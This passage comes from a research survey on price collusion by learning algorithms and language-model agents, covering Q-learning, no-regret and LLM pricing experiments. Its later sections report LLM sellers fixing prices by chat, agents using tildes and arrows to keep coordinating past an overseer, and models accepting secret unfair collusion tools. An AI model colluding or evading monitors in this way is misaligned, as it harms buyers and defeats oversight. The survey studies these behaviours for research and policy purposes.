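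This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs played a best response in about half of sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in 1,024 in which both programs did so. They believe the earlier test considered only one change of price at a time, followed by a return to the learned strategy, although the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as the best response to the rival's strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also stopped training after a fixed two million periods. When they trained five more pairs by the original stopping rule, the available gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent, but still far above 0.2 per cent. Until someone runs both calculations on the same tables, it will remain unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the training and how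 much from the test.

Nobody has shown that Q-learning programs can't learn real punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing strategies by hand into the same kind of table that these programs use, so the table can represent them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning leads to the grim trigger, and the programs in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* learned to punish a deviation for exactly one period. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), sellers take turns setting prices. The programs reached collusive equilibria when there were few prices to choose from, and increasingly fell into cycles of high prices when there were more. So punishment seems easiest to learn in very simple markets.

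Buyers pay 1.78 in either case, but the distinction may matter for how an authority intervenes. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs without letting them learn again, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A strategy of punishing undercutters should have helped somewhat against a new opponent, while a habit that two programs developed together might not. Breaking up such a pair would lower prices, at least until the new partners learned to coordinate.

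### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can be high without punishment even when every seller does the best it can. Calvano and colleagues hold that collusion requires punishment, which would imply that high prices without it come only from a seller's failure to do the best it can.

In one model, a seller adopts a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival charged. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it does not look anticompetitive. The second seller then picks its prices at random from a fixed list, with fixed probabilities, and never reacts to anything the first seller does.

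Suppose a product costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 100, and the cheaper seller gets the whole sale. The second seller charges 100 with probability 40 per cent, 75 with probability 10 per cent, and 50 and 38 with probability 25 per cent each. The first seller's sensible choices are the prices just below these four.

| First seller's price | Chance of being cheaper | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
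| 99 | 40% | 39.60 |
| 74 | 50% | 37.00 |
| 49 | 75% | 36.75 |
| 37 | 100% | 37.00 |

The no-regret algorithm therefore learns to charge 99. The second seller is then cheaper 60 per cent of the time and earns 29.50 on average. Together they collect an average of 69.10 per sale, whereas competition would have driven the price almost to zero.

The second seller could earn 98 by always charging 98, but only until the first seller learned to charge 97. Because the second seller occasionally charges low prices instead, the first seller would gain little from a moderate price cut, so it waits for the sales it can make at 99. The second seller charges these low prices with the same probability whatever the first seller does, so they are not a punishment.

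Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers obtain a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue in this way. The proven fraction is small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74 per cent of the monopoly level. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, they prove that the two sellers can be in equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to another algorithm. In that case, the high prices don't result from threats or a failure to optimise.

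A law against pricing algorithms that make threats would not cover this arrangement. Forcing the first seller to undercut would not reveal it either, because the second seller would not respond. The result depends on the second seller keeping to its random prices while the first one learns, and the proofs cover only two sellers who face fixed total demand. An audit could still detect the arrangement by measuring regret, since the second seller passes up a large profit whenever its rival charges 99. Other researchers have shown that prices become competitive if both sellers meet the stricter no-regret standard.

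### A tournament of standard learners

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms other than Q-learning in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. They matched each algorithm against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and ran each of the 28 pairings ten times, for ten million periods. The tests served as a benchmark for language models, some of which kept prices high in the same market.

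Three of the algorithms used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, the kind of information Asker and colleagues gave their programs. The other four learned only from their own profits. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), takes each price's average profit so far, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and chooses the price with the highest total.

Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in 5 of the 7 with it. On a price scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest permitted price), the three exceptions were UCB against itself at 0.93, PPO against an algorithm called weighted fictitious play at 0.46, and UCB against PPO at 0.25. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that, like Q-learning, is designed to maximise long-run profit, but it priced competitively in five of its seven pairings. An algorithm designed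 this way therefore does not necessarily learn to collude.

Bichler and colleagues do not explain the UCB result in detail, but it may arise because UCB does not choose at random. Two copies with the same experience therefore tend to try the same prices at the same time. If both charge 100, they split the sale and earn 50 each, and if both charge 60, they earn 30 each. Neither finds out what happens when it charges 60 and its rival charges 100, so the highest price looks best. Karsten Hansen and colleagues described this problem in 2021 for identical algorithms that explore in step. Two firms that installed the same program on the same day could run into it without intending to collude.

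Prices often took a long time to become competitive. When both algorithms used the rival's price, the market settled within 10,000 periods, and when only one did, the median was 50,000. When neither did, the median was 600,000, and some pairings needed several million. For sellers that change prices once an hour, 600,000 periods are 68 years. Den Boer and colleagues' objection to learned collusion therefore also applies to learned competition. If real markets are too short-lived for Q-learning programs to learn to collude, they are also too short-lived for many other programs to learn to compete, and buyers would pay the prices the programs charge while still learning.

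## Language models that set prices without talking to each other

Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A large language model can set prices without any training in the market, because its developers have already trained it on vast amounts of text, probably including textbook accounts of price competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. After 300 periods, or about ten months for a shop that changes its prices once a day, prices were above the competitive level.

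### A few words in the instructions

A language model retains no information from one call to the next, so in every period the researchers sent each agent its instructions, the cost of its product, and a warning not to charge more than a certain amount. They also sent both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with the notes it had written the period before. The agent then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and named a price. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand depended on prices or that their rival was a computer program, and the agents could not exchange messages.

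Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One, here called the profit prompt, added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, invited the agent to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned coordination, retaliation or price wars.

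Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two sellers' combined profit was close to the monopoly profit. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for the runs with the sales prompt and for two later sets of runs. Profits are per potential buyer, as in the earlier examples.

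| | Average price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt that favours early profit | 1.69 | 0.283 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.93 | 0.338 | 1 |

The reminder in the sales prompt gave the model no new information. Agents with the profit prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

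Economic theory predicts that impatient sellers collude less, so Fish and colleagues also told agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". This did not lower prices. But the instruction is weak, because even a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers earlier profit, and a discount factor of only about 0.39 is enough for two sellers in this market to sustain the monopoly price. The agents also mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

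When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm that expects its rival to use the profit prompt might therefore prefer the sales prompt. If both firms chose the sales prompt for this reason, prices would be lower than if both used the profit prompt.

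Wording also affected how agents bid in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should leave the bidders with almost no profit. Agents earned an average of 0.6 per cent of the item's value when reminded that higher bids win more often, and 11.5 per cent when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments.

The February 2026 check with GPT-5.2 shows that GPT-4 is not the only model that sets high prices. But the GPT-5.2 sellers did not coordinate especially well, and they earned less than their average price of 1.79 suggests. If every seller had charged that price, each would have earned about 0.325, and the collusion index would have been 0.89 instead of 0.43. Prices must therefore have varied a lot, either from run to run or between the two sellers in a market.

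### Rewriting an agent's notes

The agents' notes suggest one reason for the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most of these came from agents with the profit prompt. But a model's stated reasons need not be what determines its price. Fish and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call implantation, which works as follows:

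1. They take a finished run and restore it to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They replace one agent's plans with a single sentence warning against a price war, taken from another agent's notes, and erase the rest of its notes.
3. They ask the agent for a price again and compare the answer with the price it originally set.

Fish and colleagues did this 3,024 times. The warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, which is between 4 and 5 per cent of the markup at the monopoly price. The effect was 0.058 for agents with the sales prompt and 0.020 for those with the profit prompt. They conclude that the profit prompt already steered agents away from price wars, even when the agents' notes did not mention price wars.

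When the researchers implanted sentences in favour of undercutting, and again erased everything else, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the old notes cannot by itself explain both this fall and the earlier rise, so the content of the notes must have affected the price.

The test gives better evidence of cause than researchers can usually get from human managers, whose memories they cannot replace. It does not show that worries about price wars explain most of the high prices, because it measured the effect on only one price early in a run, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of the sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

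It also does not show that an undercut would have started a price war. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, who forced an agent to undercut, Fish and colleagues measured how closely each agent's price followed its rival's after period 100. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent less if its rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period. About half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the next period. With the sales prompt, an agent charged only 0.2 cents less in response to the same 10-cent difference.

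Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70 for a single period. Its profit in that period rises from 0.327 to 0.355, a gain of 0.028. If its rival responds as these estimates imply, the rival's prices over the following periods are lower by a total of about 2 cents. This reduces the undercutter's profit by only about 0.011, so the undercut is profitable.

Fish and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. A sudden large price cut might also provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price changes behind these estimates. But punishment this mild would not deter undercutting. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected undercutting to start a price war, even though their rivals would not have started one.

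### Staying out of each other's markets

Sellers can also collude by dividing up products or customers. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ran two firms that made the same two goods and decided how much of each to produce. Each firm had lower costs for one of the goods. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply.

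Suppose the price of each good is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and that each unit costs the cheaper producer 20 and the other producer 40. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each good sells 33.3 units and the other sells 13.3, both at 53.3 per unit. Each firm earns 1,289 from the two goods. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it sells 40 units at 60 and earns 1,600.

Firms can specialise innocently, since it makes sense for the producer with lower costs to make more of a good. An investigator who saw only that each firm sold the good it made best might therefore not suspect anything. But in this example each firm gives up profitable sales. It could earn another 100 in one period by selling 10 units of its rival's good. If doing so would end the arrangement permanently, the firm stays out as long as its discount factor is at least 100 / (1,700 − 1,289), or 0.24, so firms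 need little patience to sustain this kind of collusion.

Two firms' models can collude even when the firms use different models. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs from the same company.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Real sellers also differ in their aims and in what they know about their rivals. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that firms can run on their own computers. The market was the same as before, but the instructions stated each agent's discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each experiment had ten runs. A run ended when all sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of one another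 for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods if that had not happened.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

In the grim-trigger model, one short-sighted seller is enough to prevent collusion, so the third pair should have charged the competitive price of 1.47. In a typical run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The patient agent mentioned avoiding price wars in its reasoning, and it accepted being slightly more expensive than its rival. The short-sighted agent did not quite follow its instructions, because its most profitable immediate reply to 1.65 was about 1.55, but choosing 1.60 cost it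 only about 1 per cent of its profit.

Unequal data weakens collusion because a seller that cannot see its rival's prices may miss an undercut. Let ρ be the chance that it notices one, with C, D and N again standing for a seller's profits from colluding, undercutting and competing. An undercut now brings an immediate gain of D − C, but leads to punishment only with probability ρ. The condition for staying in line is

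**δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).**

For the two brickworks, D − C is 60 and C − N is 100. The threshold is 0.375 if an undercut is always noticed, 0.55 if it is noticed half the time and 0.75 if it is noticed one time in five.

In a typical run of the experiment, the agent without data on its rival kept its price at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, saw that its rival did not follow, and settled at 1.55. This fits the theory, although the less-informed agent could have learned something from its own sales.

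Keppo and colleagues repeated most of these experiments with GPT-5 mini, in five runs each. Prices again fell when the sellers differed, from 2.31 with two patient agents to 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal data, which the researchers took as confirmation that differences weaken collusion. But all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.93, and sellers earn less the further they go above it. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would be 0.14 for the two patient agents, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. So with GPT-5 mini, the differences helped buyers somewhat but probably helped sellers more.

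### Adding sellers

As the number of patient DeepSeek agents in the market increased, prices first rose and then fell. Keppo and colleagues report that three sellers charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, four charged 11 per cent more, and five charged only 3 per cent more.

These figures understate how far prices were above the competitive level, because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. In this market, the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. Lee gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

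| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number | Monopoly price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, and four raised prices by about the same percentage as two. Additional sellers made it harder to agree. Two sellers met the test for stable prices after 195 periods on average, three after 208 and four after 542. Five language models still did not compete fully, but their prices never settled within 1,000 periods, so their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period.

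### Eleven combinations of models

Lee studied a different kind of variety by mixing models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was its company's cheapest model, and Lee turned off its extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. All received the same shortened form of the profit prompt and a table of the last 20 periods.

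Every market had four sellers. Lee tested four markets in which all sellers used the same model, six with two sellers from each of two companies, and one with all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table shows results for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
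| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
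| All four models | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Results varied greatly between models. Claude agents usually settled on one price within 15 periods. Gemini agents did too, but in four runs they stayed at 3.00, the price all of them had charged in the first period. Each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit at that price, yet the agents described the outcome in their notes as stable and cooperative. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts. The GPT agents kept moving towards one another's prices without calculating profits, and in 14 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Buyers were worse off in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets than they would have been under a monopoly.

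Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with the average of the two models' own markets, sellers did better in pairings that included Gemini and worse in pairings of Claude with DeepSeek or GPT. None of these differences is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

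Opening prices help explain the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices quickly, then almost stopped changing them after about 30 periods. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a high price, while DeepSeek's undercutting pulled Claude's price down before it settled.

The market with all four models was much less collusive than the average single-model market. It is unclear whether variety protected buyers, because this market included GPT, which prevented most markets from settling. Among markets without GPT, the index averaged 0.66 for mixed pairs and 0.58 for single models. Researchers would have to test a market with several models but no GPT to separate the effect of variety from that of GPT.

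### Two kinds of difference

Keppo and colleagues concluded that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, whereas Lee found that mixing models did not by itself reduce it. The two studies mostly tested different kinds of difference. Keppo and colleagues usually kept the model the same and changed one seller's goal or the data it received. Telling a seller to ignore future profit removes its reason to collude, and hiding its rival's prices makes cheating harder to notice. Lee gave all the agents the same goal and data, so switching to another company's model did not remove the reason to collude or make cheating harder to notice.

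In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues most similar to Lee's, a larger model faced a smaller one and the price barely changed, which agrees with Lee's result.

The two studies also used different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compared every pair with two patient agents, which already charged 22 per cent above the competitive price, so collusion had more room to weaken than to strengthen. Lee's single-model markets ranged from strong collusion to none, so mixing models could move the index either way.

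The two studies also used different numbers of sellers, lengths of price history and amounts of reasoning. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once prices had stayed close together, while Lee let every run continue because prices had sometimes changed later in a pilot.

### Who gains from a high price

In Perth, BP raised its prices first and risked losing customers to stations that waited. Gemini had a similar role in Lee's markets. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, a Gemini seller earns about 0.167 per period and a DeepSeek seller about 0.197. Both earn well above the competitive profit of 0.0815, but the 6-cent price difference gives each DeepSeek seller about 0.03 more profit than a Gemini seller, which is a quarter of the full gain from collusion.

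Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Of the three models that colluded, the one that did most to raise prices earned the least. Lee compares this to older theories of price leadership, in which followers charge slightly less than the leader and take more of the sales.

Gemini could have earned more by matching DeepSeek. If all four sellers had charged 1.79, each would have earned 0.178. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller cut its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18 per cent of the time. The threat of retaliation is therefore very unlikely to have kept these prices high. The prices seem to have lasted because the agents stopped experimenting, much like the Q-learning programs that never discovered more profitable ways to undercut.

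In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the larger model led differently, by keeping its price steadier while the smaller model gradually moved its own price closer. The larger model often mentioned avoiding price wars in its reasoning. But it did not charge more than the smaller model. In a typical run, it ended at about 1.75 and the smaller model at 1.80, so the leader earned about 0.343 and the follower 0.300. In both studies, the seller with the slightly lower price earned more, whichever one had led. An authority that punished only the firm whose agent first raised the price could therefore miss the firm that gained most.

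### What the agent sees

The same kind of model can compete in one system and keep prices high in another. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer:

- **Full-record agents** name one price in every period, after reading the raw history of past prices, including their rival's.
- **Summary agents** see only a summary of their own past results. Every 25 or 50 periods they assign a probability to each price on a list, and a program then draws prices at random from that list until the next call. This is cheaper, because each call to a language model costs money.

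Two full-record agents kept prices high, and buyers received 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. Two summary agents soon approached the lowest prices on the list, and buyers received 95 per cent.

The two kinds of agent differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products. They began with full-record agents, which charged about the monopoly price. Asking these agents for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, which runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Making both changes lowered the index further, and the complete summary system reduced it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the exact effects are uncertain. But the information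 an agent received clearly mattered more than whether it named one price or several.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw the raw history and their rival's prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96 per cent of their notes. When they saw only a summary of their own results, they did so in at most 6 per cent. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that collusion weakens when one seller cannot see the other's prices.

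But hiding prices does not always protect buyers. Bichler and colleagues also paired a full-record agent with one that saw summaries and gave probabilities, this time in every period. When the second agent could see its rival's price, both moved to the highest price allowed, 0.36. The full-record agent stayed there for the last 100 periods. The second agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise went one step lower and took every customer, so it earned about two thirds of the profit.

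When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from that agent, prices fell, but only to an average of 0.26. The agent could still tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The full-record agent repeatedly raised its price, lost customers, briefly undercut its rival to win them back, and raised its price again, a pattern Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". Each version of the experiment was run only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

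A rival can also profit by undercutting an agent that keeps its price high. In another test, a full-record agent faced a standard learning algorithm that used the visible prices to work out what each alternative price would have earned. The algorithm kept its price one or two steps below the language model's. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Over the full 300 periods, the algorithm earned 71 per cent of the profit.

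Sellers may want to use language models even when the models do not raise prices. A summary agent earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while the algorithms were still experimenting. Buyers benefited from the low prices in those markets. But if competing sellers all adopt language models for this reason, the result will depend on how each firm sets up its agent. Bichler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should test the complete pricing system, including its data and memory, not just the model and its instructions.

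### From simulated shops to real ones

All these experiments used simulated buyers who followed a fixed formula. In most of them, demand changed only when prices did, costs stayed the same, and no new seller could enter. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when demand varied at random and when one seller's product was better, but demand varied only slightly. Real sellers would also have to notice that a rival had undercut them while costs, advertising and the season were affecting their sales.

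Many of the models were small or cheap. Lee used the cheapest model from each company with little or no reasoning, and Keppo and colleagues got most of their results from a 32-billion-parameter model. More capable models might coordinate better, or they might find the profitable undercuts these agents missed. Lee expects the ranking of models to become outdated quickly. Bichler and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 Terra with and without reasoning, in one run of each. Without reasoning, two agents that named single prices charged the maximum and split the profit evenly. With reasoning, the price stayed high, but one agent took 96 per cent of the profit.

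Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite Delta and Virgin Atlantic as examples, and Bichler and colleagues describe ready-made designs for shop agents that propose price changes for a human to approve. But in January 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered such systems too recent to have produced much public data. No study of language models is comparable to the study of German petrol stations.

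Asking a model whether it would collude won't give a shopkeeper a reliable answer, either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using its help to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. The response was that it would not, and that fixing prices with competitors was illegal and unethical in many places. That may have been accurate about explicit agreements, but GPT-4 agents in the experiment had already kept prices high without one.

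## Language-model agents that can send each other messages

The agents in Lee's markets could only watch one another's prices. Agents that can also send messages can propose a price, ask rivals to agree to it, and complain when somebody breaks the agreement, as the lysine producers did. Researchers have given language models this opportunity in auctions, games and simulated businesses, and most of the models took it. It is harder to say why, because the prompts usually told the agents to pursue profit or points and little else, and the agents could often tell that no real customer would pay the higher prices.

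### Price-fixing by chat

An informal study on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, put language models into an eight-round auction as three buyers and three sellers. Different models took part in the same games. In each round, sellers named a price they would accept (an ask) and buyers a price they would pay (a bid), without seeing the others' prices. If a bid and an ask matched, the buyer and seller traded at the midpoint. The agents could message one another through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp. The prompt didn't suggest a use for the channel and allowed agents to stay silent.

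Many sellers used messages to fix prices. In one game, Grok 4 told each of the three sellers what price to ask in the next round. In another, o4-mini asked its rivals to price above it so that it would win, and promised that they would take turns afterwards, much as the Japanese paving contractors did.

OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and gave the agents an "illegality score" out of 10. Of the thirteen models, Grok 4 scored 7 or more most often, in 75 per cent of its games, and Grok 3 Beta least often, in 19 per cent. Models that reason at length before acting mostly scored higher. For example, DeepSeek R1 scored 7 or more in 71 per cent of games, compared with 26 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which does not reason first.

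The scores record o3's opinion of the agents' conduct and don't measure harm to buyers. In a variant where sellers could message buyers but not other sellers, DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut everyone else. o3 scored this 10. The agreement got around the sealed bids, but competition is also meant to make sellers undercut their rivals to win customers.

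There were also no games without chat. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller claimed that the sellers had pushed the price from 66 to 83, but we can't tell how the price would have moved without chat.

The prompt never mentioned coordination. It gave each agent one goal, maximising cumulative profit, and said that the agent functioned "solely as an execution algorithm" while another system managed risk checks. An agent could reasonably infer that someone else was responsible for obeying the law. The study did not test whether agents would still collude if the prompt told them to comply with antitrust law.

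### Higher asks and fewer trades

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared markets with and without messages. Five sellers and five buyers, all based on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The agents had instructions to secure the highest possible profit by the last round, and to balance high margins against actually making trades. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten, sellers could not communicate.

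A second model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and found significantly more coordination when the sellers could message each other. Sellers who could do so also kept their asking prices above $90, the midpoint between cost and value, while those who couldn't did so only in the first ten rounds.

The table also covers three sets of sessions in which sellers could talk but faced outside pressure. The last column estimates the number of lots traded by dividing total profit by average profit per lot. The estimate is rough because the average price is not weighted by the number of lots traded in each round.

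| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, of 150 possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and a warning from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, overseer and warning | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Sellers who could talk earned more per lot but sold only about half as many, so their total profit was lower. The buyers lost more than the sellers did. Their combined gain fell from about $970 to about $410, mostly because of trades that never happened. Unlike the simulated buyers in the pricing experiments, these buyers were language models told to maximise profit, and they could hold out for a lower price.

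The results for price and profit are uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals for markets with and without messages overlap on both measures, and the interval for profit without messages runs from $385 to $919.

Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that $90 is the competitive price is also debatable. With five buyers who would each pay up to $100 and five sellers who would each accept $80, everyone can trade at any price in between. Each seller could supply at most one lot per round, so a seller that cut its price, unlike one of the brickworks, could not take all of its rivals' customers. A price of $92 might therefore mean only that the sellers bargained well. The evidence that messages made sellers coordinate is much stronger than the evidence that buyers paid a cartel price.

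The choice of model seemed to matter somewhat. In further sessions, trades averaged $91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more willing to compromise with buyers. Mixed groups averaged $89.37 and earned the most. But these intervals also overlap.

### A warning from the chief executive

In the sessions with pressure from above, Agrawal and colleagues added a message to the sellers' prompt from the company's chief executive, who told them that management was tracking the average price of each agent's completed trades and that an agent that did not maintain healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Sellers in these sessions coordinated strongly from the first round, and trades averaged more than $96. In one session, a seller urged the others to stay disciplined after ten rounds without a trade.

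The pressure may have made the sellers collude more closely, but the message also changed their goal. A seller that holds out for $97 and sells almost nothing has a high average price, whether or not it is part of a cartel. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices. They did not give the same warning to sellers who could not talk, which could have separated the two explanations.

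In other sessions, a language-model overseer read the sellers' messages, and the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. After a blatant attempt, sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Some kept signalling with a tilde or a downward arrow. One seller, still free to write at length, planned to gauge the others' mood "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Even so, the sellers coordinated less, and the average price fell to $86.24. When sellers also faced the chief executive's warning, the price was as high as with that warning alone, so the overseer no longer had much effect. Other researchers have shown that AI agents can conceal messages from an overseer.

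### Offers of an unfair advantage

In the auctions, the agents had the chat channel from the start. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a way to collude when they were free to decline it.

They used two games for four players. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge runs a growing risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and can freeze one another for a few turns.

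An agent was offered one of two secret tools, either a private channel to a partner of its choice or a set of strategic hints for the two of them. The tool became active only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer said that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing it carried no penalty. The four smallest models each received 500 offers of each tool, and the other eight each received 100.

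Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the wording of the offer. The table shows how often the models accepted the private channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Offer raises ethical concerns | Ethical concerns and possible penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
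| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 62% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, LLaMA-3-70B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Calling the tool unfair did not deter most models, but raising ethical concerns about using it stopped nearly all the larger ones. Adding a warning of disqualification or lost points mainly affected the three small models that had continued to accept. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have learned anything from the ethical wording, since it had often acknowledged the unfairness when it accepted the standard offer, giving strategic benefit as its reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the same unfairness as a reason to refuse. The ethical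 wording may have made models weigh fairness more heavily, or they may have taken it as a hint about which answer the experimenters wanted.

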